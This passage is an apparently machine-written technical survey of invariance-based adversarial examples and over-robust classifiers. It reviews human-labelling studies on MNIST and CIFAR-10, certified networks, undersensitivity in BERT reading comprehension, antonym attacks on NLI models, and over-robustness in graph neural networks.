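At a perturbation limit of 0.4, a person using an image editor changed an image's class more than twice as often as the algorithm did. The algorithm's success rates are therefore lower bounds on the share of images whose class can be changed, and even the person's rates may be too low.

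The published figures are not fully consistent, however. For the 100 automated $\ell_0$ images, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without a consensus, a total of 107. The 2019 version gives 48, 34 and 18, a total of 100, but its table still gives a success rate of 55%. For $\ell_\infty$ at 0.3, its text gives 14 changed images and its table gives 21%. The success rates in the tables probably include every image whose most common answer differs from the original label, even when fewer than 70% of people chose that answer. If so, the success rates under the 70% rule are 48% and 14%.

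These rates limit the score of a perfect classifier, one that always agrees with people, because standard adversarial accuracy counts its correct changes of prediction as errors. If 26% of images can change class at 0.3, the perfect classifier's adversarial accuracy is at most 74% at that budget, and at 0.4 it is at most 12%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained for a budget of 0.3 has 92% adversarial accuracy at that budget in these tests, so it must be wrong about some of the altered images. Sampling error does not change this conclusion. The 26% comes from 13 of 50 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 40%, and even the low end limits a perfect classifier to 84%. The stricter count of 14% limits it to about 86%.

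### How often the networks agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six networks on the successful automated images and counted how often each predicted the digit that people now saw. The baseline is an undefended ResNet-18. ABS, short for analysis by synthesis, fits a generative model to each digit and chooses the digit whose model best fits the image. Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white. The $\ell_0$ Sparse network uses a sparse Fourier transform to discard changes to a few pixels. Mądry and colleagues trained the last two networks with PGD, one at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and the other at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.

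The table gives each network's agreement with people on these images, followed by its standard adversarial accuracy at a comparable budget (25 pixels for $\ell_0$). All six agree with people on 99% of unaltered images.

| Network | $\ell_0$ agreement | $\ell_0$ adv. acc. | $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 agreement | $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 adv. acc. | $\ell_\infty$ 0.4 agreement | $\ell_\infty$ 0.4 adv. acc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
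| Undefended | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| $\ell_0$ Sparse | 38% | 45% | 19%* | 8% | 27%* | 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 63% | 0% | 77% | 8% | 60% |
| ABS | 58% | 43% | 14% | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ PGD | 56%* | 0% | 0% | 92% | 16%* | 7% |
| $\ell_2$ PGD | 27%* | 40% | 5%* | 1% | 19%* | 0% |

The undefended network's labels match people's most often on all three sets of images. At 0.3, the two networks with the highest adversarial accuracy, 92% and 77%, label none of the new digits correctly. Binary-ABS has 60% adversarial accuracy at 0.4, but its labels match people's on only 8% of the images that changed class.

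An asterisk marks a perturbation outside the limits a defence was designed for. For example, Mądry and colleagues never claimed that their $\ell_\infty$ network would withstand $\ell_0$ changes, so its 56% there does not contradict their claims, though it still shows how invariant the network is.

 

Agreement is higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 for all six networks because a smaller change is less likely to alter a network's output. An image that changes class for people at 0.3 is therefore harder for a network to classify correctly than one that needs 0.4.

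The percentages are based on only 55 images for $\ell_0$, 21 for $\ell_\infty$ at 0.3 and 37 for $\ell_\infty$ at 0.4. The undefended network's 33% is 7 images out of 21, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 55%. The samples also include only the images that changed class, so 0% agreement at 0.3 means errors on about a fifth of all the altered images.

The claim that every robust network does worse than an ordinary one also depends on which ordinary network is the baseline. In the 2019 version, the undefended network agreed with people on only 54% of the $\ell_0$ images and none of the $\ell_\infty$ ones. The robust networks' $\ell_0$ figures were the same as in 2020, so ABS and the $\ell_\infty$ PGD network did slightly better than the undefended network on those images.

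### Agreement falls as the training budget rises

Comparing networks with the same architecture avoids the baseline problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained the architecture of Mądry and colleagues with PGD at $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Larger training budgets raised adversarial accuracy and lowered agreement with people on the class-changing images. The same happened with $\ell_1$ budgets, which limit the sum of all pixel changes and were used as a stand-in for $\ell_0$. At training budgets of 5, 10 and 15, adversarial accuracy against changes of 25 pixels was 41%, 59% and 65%, while agreement on the $\ell_0$ images fell.

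The invariance also extends beyond the training budget, although the robustness does not. A network trained at 0.2 has 6% adversarial accuracy at 0.3 and 0% at 0.4, yet it agrees with people less often than the undefended network on the class-changing images at both budgets. Even training at budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement. The argument about forced errors covers only images inside the ball where the network is robust, so it does not predict this. A smaller training budget may therefore reduce the problem without removing it, at least on MNIST.

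### A certified network that misses the change

A certified network rules out the possibility that these networks only appear robust because the attacks on them were weak. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, a training method that combines interval bound propagation with a tighter way of bounding the class scores.

The method first propagates intervals forward to find the range of each unit. It then works backwards from the class scores and replaces each ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, with straight lines above and below it. For example, if a unit's input *z* is between −1 and 3, its output is between *z* and 0.75(*z* + 1). The resulting bounds on the class scores are linear in the pixels, so their worst values within the budget are easy to calculate. Training starts with these tighter bounds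 and gradually shifts to plain interval bounds, which work better at large budgets.

At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4, the large MNIST networks trained this way have a certified accuracy of 87.3% to 87.9% and an accuracy of 89.6% to 90.5% under 200 steps of PGD. The true adversarial accuracy lies between these two measurements, which differ by at most about three points.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a pre-trained network of this kind, with a proven accuracy of 87% at a perturbation limit of 0.4, on all 100 automatically generated images at that limit. It predicted the original label for 96% of the images, as expected from the certificate. But its predictions matched the labels people gave for only 63% of them, and for 12% of the 50 handmade images.

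People saw a new digit in 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. A program that always repeated the original label would therefore also have matched people's labels on 63% and 12% of the images. The network gave a label other than the original for only four of the automated images, so it correctly labelled at most four of the 37 changed digits.

The proof is still correct that, for 87% of test images, the prediction stays equal to the original label throughout the ball. The usual measure counts this as correct. But if 88% of images can change class within the ball, at least 75% of all images must be in both groups (87% + 88% − 100%). For those images, the certificate guarantees that the model misclassifies any altered version whose class has changed.

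### How an overly robust network can do well on test images

The certified networks misclassify many altered images but still have about 97% to 98% clean accuracy. For this to happen, training images of different classes must be far enough apart for a network to fit them robustly, and some feature must both survive large perturbations and predict the labels of new test images.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest one such feature for MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 1/2. This count is a fairly good clue that a digit in the dataset is an 8, and a change of 0.4 barely affects it because most pixels are close to black or white. It should be a poor clue for digits in general, since a 1 drawn with a thick pen can have more bright pixels than a thin 8.

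Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, using a threshold of 0.5. If the original pixels are exactly 0 or 1, this step undoes any perturbation smaller than 0.5, so the classifier is as accurate on these perturbed images as on clean ones. But the step also erases every faint stroke. They show a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to people and become identical after thresholding.

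To study the effect exactly, Tramèr and colleagues adapt the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with its strong and weak features. A hidden variable *z* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2}(1+1/k),\\ -z & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1/k),\end{cases} \qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac{z}{\sqrt d},\, k\right).$$

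The true class is defined as the sign of $x_1$. The number *k* sets how often the other features match the true class. *k* is large across all the inputs that people could label. With *k* = 100, $x_2$ matches the true class only 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

A dataset is a cleaned selection from these inputs. Its makers centre the digits, straighten them and leave out odd ones, so features that vary widely elsewhere become regular. The model represents this by lowering *k* to 1 + α. With α = 0.1, $x_2$ matches the true class 95.5% of the time. A small share δ of the labels, say 1%, are also wrong at random.

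One classifier predicts the sign of $x_1$, and another predicts the sign of $x_2$. The first predicts the true class of every input. Their scores are as follows.

| | Sign of $x_1$ | Sign of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on the cleaned dataset | 99% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 0.49 | 99% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 0.99 | 0% | 94.5% |
| Agreement with the true class under attack at 0.99 | 100% | 0% |
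| Agreement with the true class over all inputs, no attack | 100% | 50.5% |

At a budget of 0.49, the attacker cannot change the sign of $x_1$, which is 0.5 or −0.5, so the true class stays the same and the measure ranks the classifiers correctly. At 0.99, the attacker can move $x_1$ from 0.5 to −0.49. The first classifier's prediction then changes along with the true class, and the formula counts this as an error. The second classifier's prediction stays the same, because $x_2$ is 1 or −1 and a change of 0.99 cannot flip its sign. It keeps its 94.5%, but the attacker can make it wrong about the true class on every input, by changing the class when the prediction is right and leaving the input alone when it is already wrong.

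Adversarial training at 0.99 would favour the second classifier, because the attacker can set $x_1$ to 0 for both classes and shift the weak features until they carry no information, leaving only $x_2$. The mistake can't be detected from the cleaned dataset, because its test inputs are selected in the same way as its training inputs, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ point to different classes in only 4.5% of them, compared with 49.5% of all inputs. The visible effect is a drop in clean accuracy from 99% to 94.5%, which looks like the usual tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

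The paper's bound for the second classifier's accuracy, 1 − α/2 or 95% here, is slightly too high because it leaves out the label mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues make a more serious error when they argue that the most accurate classifier on the cleaned data uses the weak features and is therefore vulnerable to tiny perturbations. The label mistakes are independent of the features, so once $x_1$ is known, the other features add no information about the label. The most accurate classifier therefore uses $x_1$ alone and is robust at any budget below 0.5. As written, the model demonstrates excessive invariance but not excessive sensitivity.

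### Far-apart images, nearby changes of class

Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance. A classifier could therefore score 100% on both clean and adversarial accuracy over the dataset at a budget of 0.3. Yet at that budget, people saw a different digit in 21% of the automatically generated images and 26% of the handmade ones.

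Both findings can be true because the distances are measured between images in the dataset, which does not include the altered images. An attacker does not need to turn one MNIST image into another, or even get halfway there. One faint stroke may be enough to close the gaps in a 3 and make it an 8, and a stroke of brightness 0.3 changes the image by 0.3 in $\ell_\infty$ distance however many pixels it covers. The attack can also aim for a tilted or shifted digit, which MNIST lacks because its images are centred and straightened. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not contain their altered images.

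The large distances have little to do with which digit an image shows. Two pictures of the same digit usually differ somewhere by nearly the full range from black to white, so almost any two MNIST images are close to 1 apart, whether or not they show the same digit. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports the same minimum distance of 0.737 between classes, but a test accuracy of only 21.08% for a classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest training image. Random guessing would give about 10%.

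### Adding shifted and rotated images

If an overly robust network depends on regularities that cleaning introduced, putting variety back into the training data should help. In the model above, randomising $x_2$ and the weak features would leave $x_1$ as the only useful feature. No classifier could then have more than 50% adversarial accuracy at a budget of 0.99, so training at that budget would fail visibly instead of producing a network that scores well but relies on the wrong feature.

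Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST with an attacker that first rotates and shifts a digit slightly, then adds an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. During training, they sampled ten rotations and shifts of each image, ran 40 steps of PGD on each, and kept the most damaging result. During testing, they ran 100 steps of PGD on every combination of rotation and shift on their list. At budgets of 0.25 and above, training converged only if they began with a network trained at 0.2 and raised the budget in steps of 0.05.

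As predicted, high adversarial accuracy became harder to reach as the budget grew, and networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people more often on the class-changing images at 0.4 than networks trained without them. But those trained at large budgets still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. Rotations and shifts supply only some of the variety that MNIST lacks. They don't vary stroke thickness, for instance, and the method requires knowing in advance which changes preserve the class.

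### Training on class-changing images

A more direct remedy is to include the altered images in training, with the labels people give them. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried this in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), using a small convolutional network with Mądry and colleagues' architecture. They generated 500 class-changing images with the earlier algorithm and gave each the label most often chosen by ten people. For comparison, they also trained on 500 images with the algorithm's labels.

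Adversarial accuracy was measured on 100 test images attacked with PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.3, and invariance on 100 handmade images from the earlier study. The last column shows how often the models agreed with people on the handmade images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
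| Ordinary, then algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| PGD, then algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| PGD, then human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD and human labels together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows are a useful check on the earlier comparison because both networks have the same design. Adversarial training lowered agreement with people by about 22 points. This only partly replicates the original study, because it reuses that study's handmade images and their labels.

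Training with the algorithm's labels did great damage, and Rauter and colleagues conclude that those labels are often wrong. Human labels worked better, but training on the altered images after PGD training removed much of the network's robustness. Mixing altered and PGD images throughout training preserved more of it. The mixed network's adversarial accuracy is about 10 points lower than the PGD network's, but it agrees with people 13 points more often, though still less often than the ordinary network does.

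Which network is preferable depends on the attacks one expects. If a share ψ of them changes the true class and the rest do not, the combined score is

$$\psi \cdot (\text{agreement with people}) + (1-\psi)\cdot(\text{adversarial accuracy}).$$

The mixed network scores highest when ψ is between 0.430 and 0.898. The PGD network does better below that range, and the ordinary network does better above it. An earlier checkpoint of the mixed network reached 87% adversarial accuracy and 76% agreement, but both figures fluctuated widely during training, so choosing the best checkpoint in hindsight is likely to overstate the method's performance. Rauter and colleagues also caution that they used one dataset, one attack algorithm and only 500 altered images.

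In *Generating Invariance-Based Adversarial Examples*, several members of the same group (Merkle, Sirbu and colleagues, 2023) later recorded where 25 participants looked and how well they classified partly covered images under time pressure. Covering part of an image is a different kind of change from an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, so the study does not test the success rates of 21% to 88% measured with the original 40 labellers.

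## Evidence from natural images, text and graphs

People saw a different digit in many MNIST images that had been altered within $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. Photographs could be different, because a few faint strokes rarely turn one object into another and the budgets are much smaller. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about a tenth of those used on MNIST.

### Small objects in large photographs

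Tramèr and colleagues edited two ImageNet photographs by hand, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry. The edited photographs are at $\ell_2$ distances of 19 and 22 from the originals. Tramèr and colleagues say that random noise of the same size, spread over the whole photograph, is imperceptible.

The two changes can be equally large because the $\ell_2$ norm adds up squared changes wherever they occur. Changing *m* values by a typical (root-mean-square) amount *c* gives a distance of $c\sqrt{m}$. A colour photograph at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by about 12 brightness levels out of 255 gives a distance of 19. Changing only the values in a patch of 40 × 40 pixels by about 70 levels gives the same distance, and such a patch covers 3% of the photograph and can contain a small bird.

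Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a classifier robust to $\ell_2$ changes of some fixed size must either react to the harmless noise or miss the replaced object. As with the shifted 3, only the second error is unavoidable. A classifier that is robust only to smaller changes may still handle random noise of size 19 well, because random noise almost never points in the most damaging direction.

The usual budgets are also far too small for this kind of edit. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is enough to change about three colour values, the number in one pixel, by 70 levels each.

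Tramèr and colleagues also cite examples of $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Co and colleagues found that a perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues reliably fooled human labellers at 25/255, and Tsipras and colleagues blended images of one class into another at 32/255. Two groups had nevertheless tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to be robust at 32/255. All these perturbations are three to four times the usual budget for their dataset, so they are a reason not to raise the budgets, but they don't show that the current ones are too large.

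### What people see in attacked CIFAR-10 images

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked why even the best networks fail on so many images attacked at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They trained the network that leads the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench, with 73.71% adversarial accuracy at that budget.

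They began by estimating how far more computing power could raise the score. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and *E* is the loss that remains however large both become. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the fit gives *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and *E* = 0.48. Because the exponents are small, a tenfold increase in parameters divides the first term by only 1.7. Lower-quality synthetic images change *B* and raise *E*.

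A second fit, a straight line, converts the loss into accuracy:

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

The formula gives 89.8% at a loss of 0.48, close to the plateau of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. With the quality of their best synthetic images, *E* is 0.56 and the plateau is about 84%. The formula is also accurate for their record network, which has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, where it predicts about 74%. They estimate that reaching 90%, which they take to be the human level, would require roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time.

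The plateau is extrapolated far beyond the data, though. Another formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted gives *E* = 0.52, which lowers the plateau to 87%. The linear relation between loss and accuracy also can't hold everywhere, because it gives 126% accuracy at zero loss.

They then examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had succeeded against their network. Three members of the research group and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people later classified the clean versions too. On average, the people classified 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25% lower than on the clean versions, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly.

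Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original class, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong class, such as "dog" when the original showed a horse. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

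| Group of images | Number | Share of the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Network correct under attack | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network wrong, original class still visible | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network wrong, no clear object | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network wrong, most people agree with it | about 284 | 2.8% |

The assumption about labels fails at the standard budget, but this failure explains only a minority of the network's errors. In about 284 cases, the formula counted as an error a prediction that most people shared, while in 1,902 cases people could still recognise the original object and the network could not.

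Without the invalid images, the network's adversarial accuracy rises to 79.49%. This figure is probably too high, because an attack needs only one misclassified point per image, and the ball around an image with an invalid attacked version may also contain a valid one that the network misclassifies. Some of the 727 images may also have been hard to recognise before the attack, since people made mistakes on the clean versions too. On the other hand, the rule for validity is lenient, because one confident person can make an image valid even if everyone else disagrees.

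The human test does not measure invariance-based errors. AutoAttack searches for points where the prediction changes, so the 2,629 images include none on which the network kept its original prediction after the true class had changed. The 284 images show that the true class can change within 8/255 for at least a few per cent of the test set. This is well below the 26.29% at which the most robust network would be certain to have invariance-based errors, but the actual share could be higher because AutoAttack does not search for changes in the true class.

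Bartoldson and colleagues add the people's correct answers to the 7,371 images the network got right, which gives a human accuracy of 90.46%. This is close to the plateau of their scaling fit, and they conclude that perfect robustness is impossible. The agreement may be a coincidence, because nobody tested whether people would get all 7,371 of those images right, and the attack targeted the network, not people.

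Images that people misread do not limit adversarial accuracy, because a network gets credit for still answering "horse" when the altered image looks like a dog to everyone. An overly robust MNIST network could outscore a perfect classifier in this way. A network could therefore score far above 90% on CIFAR-10, but if the human estimate is right, part of that score would come from ignoring changes that people can see.

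Adversarial training might already encourage this. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks partly like a dog after a ten-step PGD attack of the kind used in training. The image would keep the label "horse" during training. They do not count how many training images are affected.

### Internal representations of robust networks

Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study by Gaziv and colleagues in which perturbations designed to attack a network fooled people more easily when that network had been trained for robustness. This suggests that robust training makes networks rely more on features that people also use. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues found direct evidence of this change inside the networks in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019).

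They compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on Restricted ImageNet and ImageNet. The representation *R*(*x*) is the output of the last layer before the class scores. Starting from a source image $x_1$, they searched for a change that would match the representation of a different target image $x_2$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2.$$

With an ordinary network, the result often looked almost exactly like the source, even though the network represented it almost exactly like the target. With a robust network, the result looked like the target, including when the search started from noise and when the target came from a class not in the network's training data.

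Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from the source in $\ell_2$ distance. A small change brought the ordinary network's representation close to the target's, but the robust network's came close only when the limit was much larger than the budget used in training. Training for robustness to small changes had therefore also affected the network's behaviour under much larger ones. The evidence is sample images and this comparison of distances, without a count of how often people saw the target.

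Feather and colleagues' later tests with human labellers support the same conclusion, though a gap between networks and people remained. The apparent size of that gap depends on the method. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) follows the same general procedure, generating images with matching representations and asking people whether they look alike. It reports that changing the loss function used to generate the images can lead to very different conclusions about the same networks.

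A network represents a huge number of images in nearly the same way as the target, and a search finds only one of them. If the loss also rewards natural-looking images, the search will tend to find one that resembles the target, whereas a loss that rewards visible differences will push it toward images that look least like the target. Finding one image that resembles the target therefore doesn't prove that all the others do.

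These results can be reconciled with the MNIST experiments, in which robust networks missed more changes of class than ordinary ones, because a network can represent two images differently and still predict the same class for both. Suppose a network predicts 3 when an internal score is positive and 8 when it is negative. A clear 3 has a score of 10, and an added stroke that makes it an 8 for people lowers the score to 2. The network still predicts 3, so the second image is an invariance-based adversarial example. But the two images would not count as a match in Engstrom and colleagues' search, because their representations are quite different.

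The perturbation budgets also differ. Training against changes too small to affect the class can teach a network to ignore meaningless patterns, but training against large changes also teaches it to ignore meaningful ones. Better representations on photographs are therefore compatible with excessive invariance on MNIST, and they do not guarantee that a robust network predicts the right class after a small but meaningful change.

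### Reading comprehension and undersensitivity

In text, a program can change the correct answer without having to generate a convincing picture. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a language model, trained to answer questions about a passage using the SQuAD2.0 dataset. Some questions in SQuAD2.0 have no answer in the passage, and the model should say so.

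In one passage, the Spanish rename Fort Caroline "San Mateo". Asked for the fort's new name, BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. Asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to, it gave the same answer with 99% probability. Welbl and colleagues call this undersensitivity.

Their attack replaces either names with others of the same type, such as one country with another, or words with others of the same part of speech. It tries up to η randomly chosen replacements at each step, keeps the five most promising questions, and makes up to ρ replacements in a row. It succeeds if the model gives its original answer *ŷ* to the new question *x′* with a higher probability than before:

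$$P(\hat y \mid x') > P(\hat y \mid x).$$

This is stricter than just keeping the same answer. Even so, changing one name with η = 32 succeeded on 34% of questions, and making up to six changes with η = 256 succeeded on 54.7%. Changing other words succeeded on over 60% of questions with the smaller search and up to 95% with a larger one.

Not every altered question has a new correct answer. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each type and judged 84% of the name changes valid but only 51% of the word changes. The invalid changes included ungrammatical questions, nonsense and paraphrases. If the 84% rate holds for all successful name changes, BERT was vulnerable to a valid name attack on at least 46% of questions.

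Two remedies added altered questions to the training data with "no answer" as the label. Data augmentation picked the alterations at random, while adversarial training searched for ones that fooled the current model. Augmentation reduced the success rate of the name attack from 54.7% to 18.9%, and adversarial training reduced it to 28.3%. Overall performance hardly changed, but with augmentation the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable questions and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable ones. Part of the protection may therefore come from the model answering "no answer" more often.

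The benefit extended to names not seen in training. On these, the attack succeeded on 51.7% of questions with ordinary training, 20.7% with augmentation and 23.8% with adversarial training. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, augmentation lowered the attack's success rate against a smaller BERT model from 37.3% to 20.8%.

Another test suggests that limited variety in the training data is one cause. If each training passage contains only one number, a model can answer "how many" questions by picking that number and ignoring the rest of the question. Welbl and colleagues trained on such passages and tested on passages with several numbers. Augmentation raised the F1 score from 48.0 to 58.9. As with the count of bright pixels on MNIST, the model had learned a shortcut that worked on the dataset but not on the wider task.

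BERT had no robustness training in the original attack, so the results show that ordinary language models can be too invariant, but not that robustness training causes this.

### Synonyms and antonyms

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested whether robustness training makes the problem worse. They call sensitivity-based adversarial examples "fickle" and invariance-based ones "obstinate". They created fickle examples by replacing any number of words with near-synonyms, and obstinate ones by replacing a single word with an antonym.

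The experiments used two tasks in which replacing a word with its antonym is likely to change the answer. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. In one original QQP pair, both questions are about the difference between analog and digital systems. Changing "difference" to "sameness" in one question should mean that the two are no longer duplicates, but BERT became more confident that they were.

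Chen and colleagues trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, in the ordinary way and with two defences against synonym attacks, A2T and SAFER. A2T is a form of adversarial training, and SAFER randomly replaces words with synonyms during training to obtain a certifiable model. Each cell gives the success rates of the synonym attack and the antonym attack, in that order, as percentages. Lower is better for both.

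| Task and model | Ordinary | A2T | SAFER | Balanced (triplet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 36.6 / 57.5 | 21.7 / 56.5 | 10.6 / 63.3 | 25.7 / 34.3 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 30.9 / 55.9 | 19.8 / 56.8 | 10.0 / 67.2 | 27.5 / 33.0 |
| QQP, BERT | 21.2 / 44.9 | 14.7 / 36.3 | 4.8 / 50.1 | 15.7 / 16.2 |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 18.9 / 40.5 | 13.0 / 42.4 | 4.9 / 46.1 | 16.9 / 13.0 |

SAFER made the synonym attack much less successful and the antonym attack 5 to 11 points more successful in every case. A2T barely changed the antonym attack's success rate in three cases and lowered it by almost nine points in the fourth. Chen and colleagues describe both defences as more vulnerable to obstinate examples, but their figures support this only for SAFER. When they added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, SAFER showed the trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

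The last column shows their remedy, which trains on both kinds of altered text. In addition to the ordinary loss, the triplet version uses

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,\tilde x_f) + m - d(x,\tilde x_o)\big),$$

where *d* is a distance between the model's internal representations, $\tilde x_f$ is the version with synonyms and $\tilde x_o$ the version with an antonym. The term is zero only if the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin *m*. Training therefore pulls synonyms closer and pushes antonyms away. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within about half a point of ordinary training. Compared with SAFER, however, the balanced models gave up much of the protection against synonyms.

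The labels in these tests are less certain than in the MNIST study. Chen and colleagues assume that an antonym changes the correct answer, but they point out that it sometimes does not. For example, "the weather is great, we should go out" still implies an outdoor activity when "great" is replaced with "bad". The test would count an unchanged prediction as a failure even though it is right. The balanced models also trained on the same kind of word replacements the attacks used, so their improvement may not carry over to other changes of meaning.

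### Graphs with a known class model

A graph consists of items, called nodes, joined by connections, called edges. A graph neural network can predict a node's class, such as the subject of a scientific paper, from its own features and those of its neighbours. Attackers can usually add or remove a limited number of edges, but nobody can judge by eye whether a small change to a large graph alters a node's true class. Many nodes have only one or two edges, so even a limit of four is large for them.

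Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, solved the labelling problem by generating graphs from a known distribution. Each node belongs to one of two equally likely classes. Its features follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on the class, and the two means are *K* standard deviations apart. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they do not. Gosch and colleagues could then calculate the Bayes classifier exactly and use it as the oracle.

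A single edge is strong evidence in this model. A neighbour from class A makes a node 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely to belong to A. Suppose a node has three neighbours from A and one from B, and its features don't help identify its class. The edges favour A by a factor of 4.2² ≈ 18. After an attacker connects the node to three more nodes from B, the edges favour B by a factor of 4.2. An accurate classifier should therefore change its prediction from A to B.

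Gosch and colleagues trained on graphs of 1,000 nodes, with ten graphs for each value of *K*. They then added 1,000 test nodes to each graph, one at a time. The table shows the share of test nodes whose most probable class changed when the team added edges between these nodes and nodes of the other class.

| Edges added | *K* = 1 | *K* = 2 | *K* = 3 | *K* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
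| 2 | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| As many as the node already had | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than the node already had | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

At *K* = 1, the best possible accuracy is 68.4% from features alone and 91.7% from features and edges together. At *K* = 5, features alone give 99.3%, and adding a few edges rarely changes the most probable class.

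To measure how far a network's robustness goes beyond these changes, Gosch and colleagues first find how many edge changes its predictions survive, relative to each node's number of edges. They call the average *R*(*f*). They then count only changes that leave the Bayes classifier's answer the same, which gives *R*(*f*, *g*), where *g* is the Bayes classifier. Over-robustness is the share of the measured robustness that disappears:

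$$R^{over} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

If a model's predictions stay the same on average when up to 80% of a node's edges are changed, but the figure is 60% when counting only changes that preserve the node's true class, over-robustness is 25% (1 − 60/80).

All six types of graph neural network tested were over-robust when the edges mattered. With *K* = 0.5 and a budget equal to the node's number of edges, 30.3% of the robustness of a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design, was over-robustness. This was measured with a deliberately weak attack, which connects the node to members of the other class with similar features. A stronger attack called Nettack, which looks for edges that fool the network, finds more real errors, so the measured robustness is lower. With Nettack, the over-robust share fell to 11.4%. The exact share therefore depends as much on the attack as on the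 network, though it was above zero in both cases.

A classifier that ignores edges is perfectly robust to changes in them, so its over-robustness is the maximum. At *K* = 0.1, where the features are almost useless, that maximum was 43%, and the graph neural networks came close to it without having been trained for robustness.

These networks may be over-robust partly because they use the features of a node's neighbours but not the neighbours' known labels. Label propagation spreads known labels along the graph's edges. Adding it to the GCN reduced over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy, and often improved robustness to changes that preserve the class.

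The Bayes classifier is a clear reference, but it identifies the most probable class, which need not be the node's original class. The model generates the class before the edges, so an attacker who later adds edges does not change the class. For example, a person who befriends several members of a rival club has not necessarily joined it. Over-robustness is an error if the class depends on the current edges, but it can be desirable if the edges are only evidence of the class and an attacker has falsified that evidence. Tsipras and colleagues' model, which has many weak features, also allows either interpretation.

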